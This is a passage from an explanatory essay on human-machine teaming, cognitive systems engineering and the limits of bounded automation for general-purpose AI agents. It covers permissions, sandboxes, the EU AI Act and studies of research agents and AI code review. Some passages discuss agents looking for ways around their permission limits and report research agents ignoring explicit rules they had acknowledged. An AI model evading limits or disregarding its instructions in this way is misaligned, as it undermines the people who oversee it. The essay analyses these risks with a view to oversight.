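Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. They had nine months to prepare, and the link to the robot had a delay of at least half a second.

The table helped the engineers decide what not to automate. The operator could easily recognise the hose on a screen, so they wrote no software to find it. They tried to automate grasping the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements, but this failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't detect whether it had hold of the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. They then split the recording into steps that the operator could preview, change, repeat or skip.

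Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 such recordings. Half needed the operator to intervene, and eight failed, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1 percent used an older method that controlled each joint separately, and without it the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer simplifying the interface might well have removed joint control because operators rarely used it.

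The team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60 against 39 for the runner-up. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so falling less doesn't explain the win. This fits the claim that the winning system was better at recovering from trouble, but the result is weak evidence for the method. The inventors of coactive design also built the winning system, and a contest can't separate the effect of the method from that of the team's walking software or the operator's skill. Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. A fairer trial would give several teams the same problem and train only half of them in the method.

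### Fourteen rules of thumb

The 14 joint-activity heuristics that Jalaeian and colleagues published in December 2025 require less of a designer than an interdependence table does. The heuristics draw on articles from display design, human factors, cognitive psychology and computer science, as well as cognitive systems engineering. They are grouped under five things a team has to do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, shift perspective and coordinate.

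Several of the rules apply to past failures. One requires a display to show the machine's current mode, how the machine behaves in it, and what would make it change to another. The window on the Air Inter A320 did not do this well. Another rule requires that people have enough spare time to do the job, if necessary, without relying fully on the machine. An air traffic controller loses that time when her managers raise her load from 8 aircraft to 14 because she has a good tool.

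The most demanding rule is that the display must reveal a mismatch between the machine and the world even when the machine has not detected one. To do this, Jalaeian and colleagues suggest showing the data the machine is using next to other data about the same situation. On the 737 MAX, a designer could have applied the rule by displaying the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors side by side.

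At least one of the rules is too broad. Jalaeian and colleagues want people always to be able to take full control, and cite the 737 MAX as an example of what happens when they can't. That is good advice for a system that moves the tail of an aircraft repeatedly over several minutes, but it is less helpful for a car's emergency brake, which is useful because it acts before the driver can.

Practitioners tried the rules in two rounds. In the first, eight people used an early version to evaluate five designs. The researchers then revised the rules and gave them to 13 other people with one to 25 years' experience. Each evaluated two technologies, scoring every rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and giving reasons. The researchers looked for themes in the scores and comments, then revised the rules again.

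These trials don't fully show even whether designers can use the rules, because Jalaeian and colleagues don't report how often two people gave the same product the same score. If one evaluator gives an alarm system a 2 and another gives it a 5, a company can't learn much from either score. The researchers themselves call for an empirical evaluation of the rules in practice.

### Testing people and machine together

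In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Michael Rayo, who helped write the heuristics, says that a technology that does well on them "probably still isn't quite ready", because someone also has to measure how people perform with it.

Since 2020, his laboratory has developed a way of doing this called joint activity testing. The testers choose a range of cases, including some that the machine handles well, some that it handles poorly or only passably, and some that it gets badly wrong. People work through the cases with and without the machine. The testers then plot joint performance against difficulty. According to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, the plot shows where a system is brittle.

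An invented example shows why they don't just report an average. A hospital is choosing between two tools that help nurses decide which patients need urgent attention. The figures are the percentages of patients that nurses judge correctly.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Nurses alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 80% | 80 | 90 | 86 |
| Tool is mediocre | 15% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
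| Tool is badly wrong | 5% | 80 | 20 | 78 |
| Average | | 80 | 85 | 84.7 |

Tool A has a slightly higher average, but nurses using it misjudge four in five of the patients it is badly wrong about. With tool B, they do nearly as well on those patients as they would alone. Most hospitals would choose tool B once they saw the separate rows.

*Joint Activity Testing*, a 2021 poster from the Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab, covers uses of the method in four fields. Most of the lab's studies had 20 to 30 participants. The largest, the 2025 experiment on AI predictions for nurses, had 462 and found that misleading predictions did more harm than accurate ones did good.

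Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that testing people and AI together is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, takes expertise, and can't cover every situation before deployment. They still call it the only reliable way to predict how a tool will affect real work. That claim goes further than their evidence, because the article doesn't compare the method's predictions with what happened after any product went into use. They also report that every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities. All the products may have had them, but the method would be more convincing if it had also found some products without any.

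For bounded automation, joint activity testing measures how often the person and machine fail together on cases outside the machine's competence, which a proof does not establish. The test covers only the kinds of difficult case that the testers thought to include, and it doesn't show how common those cases are in service. If tool A were badly wrong about one patient in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the hospital might reasonably prefer it.

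### What reached the rule books

Some of these ideas also appear in safety rules, although similar wording doesn't prove that regulators took them from this discipline.

The best-documented link is to 14 CFR 25.1302, an American airworthiness rule that took effect in 2013 and covers the equipment pilots use in the cockpit. The rule requires the equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had. These requirements are very close to the discipline's own terms: predictable, directable and observable.

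Cognitive systems engineers had some part in the rule's origins, as did many other people. Sarter and Woods contributed to the FAA team's 1996 report on modern cockpits, and the rule grew out of a review of certification standards that followed that report. A working group of regulators and manufacturers then drafted the text, which Europe adopted several years before the United States did.

The link is less clear for NUREG-0711, the guide that NRC staff use to review how a company has handled human factors in designing a nuclear plant. One of the twelve elements in the 2012 edition is validation, in which crews run realistic scenarios in a simulator so that reviewers can judge the hardware, software and people as a whole. This fits Hollnagel and Woods's thinking, but Three Mile Island had already given the NRC ample reason to test whole crews. Another element is function allocation, which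 requires the company to justify giving each function to people, machines or both.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts systems into three levels: assistance to people, human-AI teaming and advanced automation. The teaming level has two grades. In cooperation, the machine follows a division of tasks fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and machine share an understanding of the situation and can redivide the tasks during the work. Applicants must also define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Collaboration clearly resembles joint activity, but talk of human-machine teams had spread far beyond cognitive systems engineering by 2024, so the agency may not have taken the idea from that field.

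The NRC and the European agency both require developers to decide who does what and then to consider how people and machines will coordinate. Defenders of function allocation had reached roughly the same position.

### Vague terms, missing controls and late arrivals

Critics complain that terms such as "team player" are too vague to design from. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the argument over whether AI systems are tools, teammates or participants in joint activity. One strict definition requires teammates to trust each other and put the group's needs before their own. Other researchers require much less, and some think a working dog is a better comparison than a human colleague. Sarkar, who opposes the whole idea, points out that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer.

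The choice between "tool" and "teammate" matters less to an engineer than it does in this argument. With either word, the person working with Fong's robot still has to see the obstacle, and the robot still has to wait for an answer. Johnson and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness fairly well, because they define their terms and derive specific requirements from them. The ten challenges are more open to that charge, since two engineers could disagree about whether a machine had met the first one.

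A more serious criticism is that much of the field's evidence comes from accidents and observations of people at work, usually without a comparison group. Its researchers have also run controlled experiments, such as those on flight planning and on ecological displays for nuclear crews. But these were small, and they were better at revealing problems than at showing that a particular design method solves them.

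McCarthy found "few measurable examples" of a person and a machine meeting Woods's standard of doing better together than either could alone. He describes one in detail, a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues of predictions about chemical compounds. Chemists alone were right about 66 percent of the time and the machine alone about 72 percent. When chemists guided the machine's choice of data, accuracy was about 76 percent, a useful but modest gain of four points over the machine alone. McCarthy considers joint activity testing promising but not yet definitive, and he recommends it to designers whatever they call their machines.

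*Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report by the US National Academies, reviewed the subject for the Air Force. The committee saw value in treating people and AI as a team, but much of the report is a research agenda, with several dozen objectives that include better ways to measure how such teams perform. Most of the committee members were human factors specialists, so their support for the idea came from within the field. The long list of unanswered questions is stronger evidence of the field's state, because the members had good reason to report progress.

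Cognitive systems engineers also tend to arrive late in a project, when the design is nearly fixed and they can do little but criticise it. This is a particular problem because the field's main requirements are hard to add afterwards. Christoffersen and Woods insisted in 2002 that engineers must design in observability and directability from the beginning. If a controller never records why it chose an action, a better screen can't display the reason.

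Researchers have begun to produce methods for earlier stages. Morey, Gifford and Rayo (2024), in *Early Investments for Teaming Dividends*, describe developing an algorithm that predicts when patients will deteriorate, with the human-machine team's performance as the goal rather than the algorithm's accuracy. Rayo's laboratory is writing software that makes joint activity tests quicker to prepare, so that companies can test prototypes while changes are still affordable. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) introduces a toolkit that simulates how people and robots would coordinate before anyone pays for a physical prototype, and demonstrates it on a disaster robot. Such a simulation can show that a plan would leave an operator with three urgent requests at once, but not how a real operator would respond, so a company would still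 have to test people with the finished machine.

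## Whether the safeguard survives general-purpose AI

A company has to know what job a machine will do before it can write a specification for bounded automation or test people with the finished machine. General-purpose AI has no fixed job. The same model may translate a menu and rewrite a payroll program, although its developers planned for neither in any detail. Companies now sell such models as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account.

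One reason a general-purpose agent's work is not well-defined is that nobody can list its inputs. A program could try all 10,251 inputs to the heated vessel's controller, but a 100-word request drawn from only 1,000 common words could take 10³⁰⁰ forms. Although most of those would be nonsense, there would still be far too many sensible ones to test.

There is often no agreed test of success, either. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people judge much of what agents produce by whether it is useful, suits the situation or is ethically acceptable, and they can reasonably disagree. An agent may also change between uses because its developer updates the model, alters its instructions or connects new tools, so a test in March may be poor evidence about the agent in June. Rueß and Burton had already argued that AI weakens the three supports of traditional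 safety engineering, and a general-purpose agent weakens all three more than a car's emergency brake does.

### Limits on permissions

An engineer can still write down what a general-purpose agent may do. Suppose a personal assistant can read its user's diary, draft emails without sending them, and make up to four purchases a day of at most £50 each. If separate software enforces these limits, the assistant can't spend more than £200 a day, whatever anyone asks it to do. This holds in every case, including untested ones, as a claim about bounded automation should. But the limits only cap the loss, and the assistant could still buy four useless things a day.

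Limits on where a system is used work similarly. Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that serves the same purpose as the fence around a welding robot.

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) want users to be able to restrict an agent's resources, tools and scope of work without specifying every action. Repeated requests for approval are a burden, and asking a person achieves little if she lacks the time, context or expertise to judge. If an assistant requested approval for 200 actions a day and each request took 30 seconds to review, its user would spend 100 minutes a day on approvals.

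The example of a personal assistant shows that permissions can be too coarse. Permission to change the diary would let the assistant move a routine appointment, which may be fine, but also cancel an important meeting, which may not be. A rule that separated the two would need a test of importance, which nobody can write down in full. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an assistant that can read private files and send email can leak the files. With twenty permissions, an engineer could check all 190 pairs, but there are also 1,140 groups of three to check.

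The limits also have to hold against the agent itself. The fence around a welding robot only has to contain an arm that follows a set path. An agent chooses its own steps and may change its plan when one fails, so an engineer can't assume it won't look for a way around its limits.

The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding its limits, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. Agents that run on the same model may instead fail together, as Waymo's stalled cars did. Engineers therefore have good reason to check the software that enforces permissions as thoroughly as they would once have checked the task.

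### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

Legislators designed much of the European Union's AI Act (2024) around products with a stated use. The Act calls this the intended purpose, which covers the use, context and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act classes recruitment as high-risk, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must assess the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse, test the software against its purpose, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The rules on oversight mention people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The intended purpose plays roughly the same role as a driverless car's operational design domain, which sets out the conditions the car is designed to drive in.

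The provider of a general-purpose model can't state a purpose in this sense, and the European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for such models. The final Act has a chapter for them, which requires developers to document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of what they trained it on. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Because these models have no specific task, the Act uses computation as a proxy for capability and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

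A general-purpose model regains a defined purpose when someone uses it for a specific task. A firm that adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, and it then has a defined task to test the system against. This seems a sensible way to limit a general model. It works less well when a manager pastes 40 applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five. Doing so may legally change the system's purpose, but she is unlikely to write a risk assessment first.

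### Keeping AI narrow

Another answer is to avoid building general agents, or at least the most powerful ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) proposed that developers supply advanced AI as a range of services, each with a particular job. Developers can test a stable product with a specific purpose extensively before release. His main example is a translation program, which takes in text, returns text and stops. More knowledge of history or chemistry may improve its translations without giving the program another goal.

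Drexler also maintained that developers can keep a system to its task without formally specifying the task, which departs from Reason's rule. Translation supports his claim, because nobody can specify it in full, yet a translation system is bounded by being able only to return text. This makes it safe for much the same reason as the assistant with a spending limit, though its translations may still be wrong.

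He thought services could still empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and he wanted more research on how to stop a set of services from behaving like an agent. He also expected general agents to offer no compelling value beyond that of services. That forecast looks weaker now that companies sell agents for open-ended work, although he meant far more independent systems than these.

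In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes using liability law to keep AI limited. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers and operators of a system with all three would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing rules. A highly capable, general system that can't act by itself and an autonomous assistant of limited ability would also avoid the higher liability.

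These properties are easy to change after release. A model that only answers questions becomes more autonomous as soon as someone connects it to tools. Aguirre's rule partly covers this, because it applies to the system's operator as well as its creator.

As a backstop, he proposes a legal cap on the total computation that goes into any model's output, starting at 10²⁷ operations. He accepts that computation is only a rough guide to capability and that the cap might have to fall. One study he cites found that the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model within the cap could in five years match one that would need almost 100 times the cap today.

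Narrow AI preserves more of bounded automation than the other answers, because developers can still test a product against its purpose. It also requires the most from governments. Aguirre wants at least China and the United States to agree not to build superintelligence, and he criticises the AI Act for regulating general-purpose models without prohibiting the most dangerous kind.

### What agents did with an open research question

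Developers who rely on growing capability expect a good enough agent to handle cases that nobody listed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report some support for this. Agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years earlier, and they have beaten people at narrow jobs such as speeding up the training of a small language model. But those jobs are scored automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would do without an automatic score.

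Researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to processors to answer each question and write a paper. It could search the web, but the original findings weren't there. The original authors graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

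| Part of the work | What the agents did | Could a fixed rule check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments on rented processors | Fixed all but one of the faults they met | Mostly |
| Proposing first ideas | Produced ideas the authors found reasonable and similar to their own | No |
| Deciding whether an idea had failed | Dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours | No |
| Responding to criticism | Added caveats instead of redesigning the study | No |
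| Keeping to nine pages | Ran onto a tenth page in both papers | Yes |

This mostly fits the distinction between specified and open work, but not entirely. The agents did well at one open task, proposing ideas, but failed to keep to a page limit that anyone could check. The engineering also included faults that nobody had listed, such as rented machines that kept crashing because a directory was missing. An agent could handle that fault because it could see whether its repair worked. Bounded automation requires both a complete list of inputs and a clear test of success, but for agents like these, the test may matter more.

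The page limit also shows that an instruction is a weak way to constrain an agent. The agents acknowledged several explicit rules early on but later ignored them. A very short program could have enforced the page limit by rejecting a tenth page.

AI reviewers read the agents' drafts repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents gave these about the same weight as the minor complaints mixed in with them. This doesn't show whether the AI reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

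The study covered only two research questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways when given one of the questions. But stronger models already existed, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest because Anthropic had deliberately limited what that model could do in this field.

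The team's forecasts are a good reason not to treat these failures as permanent. Of the 11 collaborators who answered, nine mistakenly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering faults.

Even if later agents write excellent papers, their record will be like Waymo's mileage, evidence of good average performance on the cases they happened to meet. Such a record is harder to compile for open-ended work, which has no agreed equivalent of a crash. A more capable agent may also be harder to keep within its permissions.

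### Who checked the code

Software companies mostly don't leave an agent alone for six days. A developer uses it to write a pull request, a proposed change to a program, and a colleague reviews it before it goes in. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them from January 2024 to April 2026.

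| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI caused only part of the doubling. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, but the true figure could be lower or higher because developers chose when to start.

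For every 1,000 pull requests before, there were about 3,100 afterwards, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Pull requests with a written human comment rose from about 390 to 650, so people did more careful reviewing in total. But pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to 990.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps there was harm that reversals don't reveal, such as code that works but nobody at the company understands. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out harm. They also regard the gain in output as an upper bound, because this company put no limit on its AI budget and had many new programs to work on.

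According to the law of stretched systems, people soon fill any capacity a new tool frees. This company is a poor test of the law because its management had ordered the increase. It is much better evidence about using people as a fallback. The reviewers were there to catch the machine's mistakes, but nobody had planned for each reviewer's load to double.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that AI-written changes were about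 as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month. The amount of code seems to reduce checking more than the fact that AI wrote it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, most changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from developers with little ownership of the code got through faster than those from core members.

### Designing people and agents together

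Several recent papers propose treating the person and the agent as one system, as Hollnagel and Woods did with operators and control rooms. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build such systems before pursuing full autonomy. They say the agent should ask when a goal is ambiguous instead of guessing. They also think a human supervisor would make accountability simpler, because the supervisor could often be the legally responsible party.

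Woods described the weakness of that arrangement in 1985, warning about users who are responsible for a decision but can only accept or reject what a machine offers. Making a code reviewer responsible doesn't give her time to read twice as many changes. Zou and colleagues recognise part of this problem, complaining that evaluations often ignore the burden on the people involved.

Mirsky and colleagues want an agent's software to record who is responsible for each part of the work and which commitments are outstanding, so that people and agents coordinate again after a failure. Older research on shared control offers rules for when a machine should act, ask, wait or hand back control. These rules balance the quality of the likely decision against delay and the disruption of interrupting someone. Mirsky and colleagues caution that the guarantees these rules provide may not hold if the agent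 misreads an instruction or a tool has an unexpected effect.

Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, thinks AI changes the relationship more deeply. Xu writes that older machines wait for instructions, while AI systems can start actions themselves. This contrast is too sharp, because Boeing 737-300 pilots were already complaining about a flight management system that changed mode without a command. Xu takes seriously Shneiderman's worry that calling machines teammates could weaken human control, and insists that people keep the final say.

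Lou and colleagues ask what happens to situation awareness when one team member is an agent. They think people and agents still need a compatible understanding of what is happening and what will happen next, but they doubt the usual assumption that repeated exchanges make their understanding more compatible. Suppose an assistant shortens two meetings and its user doesn't object. It infers that she prefers short meetings and shortens the rest, while she assumes that the other people asked for the change, and both wrong guesses grow stronger each day she doesn't complain.

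These papers offer designs and research questions more than results. The research experiment suggests one way to test them. David Africa, who had helped set one of the questions, noticed in a progress report that the agent's ideas were growing narrower as it discarded each one, but he could not redirect it because the design left the agent to work alone. A further trial could give the researcher an hour a day with the agent and compare the resulting papers with those written by agents working alone and by researchers who have the same amount of time but no agent.

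### Which older findings apply to agents

People can check a machine's work less thoroughly as it produces more. The evidence for this comes from general-purpose AI itself, although mostly from one company. Claims about bounded machines also logically depend on conditions. A spending limit, for example, protects the user only while the software that enforces it works.

Other findings come from AI tools that each produced one kind of output. Misleading predictions harmed nurses' judgement, and colonoscopists may have searched less well after a few months with an AI tool. It is reasonable to worry that programmers who hand whole projects to agents will become worse at finding faults, but for now that worry rests on an analogy with doctors and pilots.

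The comparison with mode errors is also an analogy. When a developer updates an agent overnight, the same request may produce a different result the next day, which is a little like an aircraft changing mode without a command. But pilots had a fixed set of modes to learn and a display that named the current one. An agent's user has neither, so the problem could be worse than it was in the cockpit, and the remedies used there may not help. The lumberjack effect is even less certain to apply to agents, because researchers had little evidence of it among skilled people even with older machines.

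Research on how drivers take over from a car's automation matters less here, since an agent that writes software seldom needs a person to step in within two seconds. Ecological displays are hard to transfer because they depend on relationships such as the conservation of mass, and a research project has nothing comparable. Accounts do have to balance, however, so a designer could build such a display for an agent that handles payments. A bookkeeper could then see that money was missing without knowing in advance how the agent might lose it.
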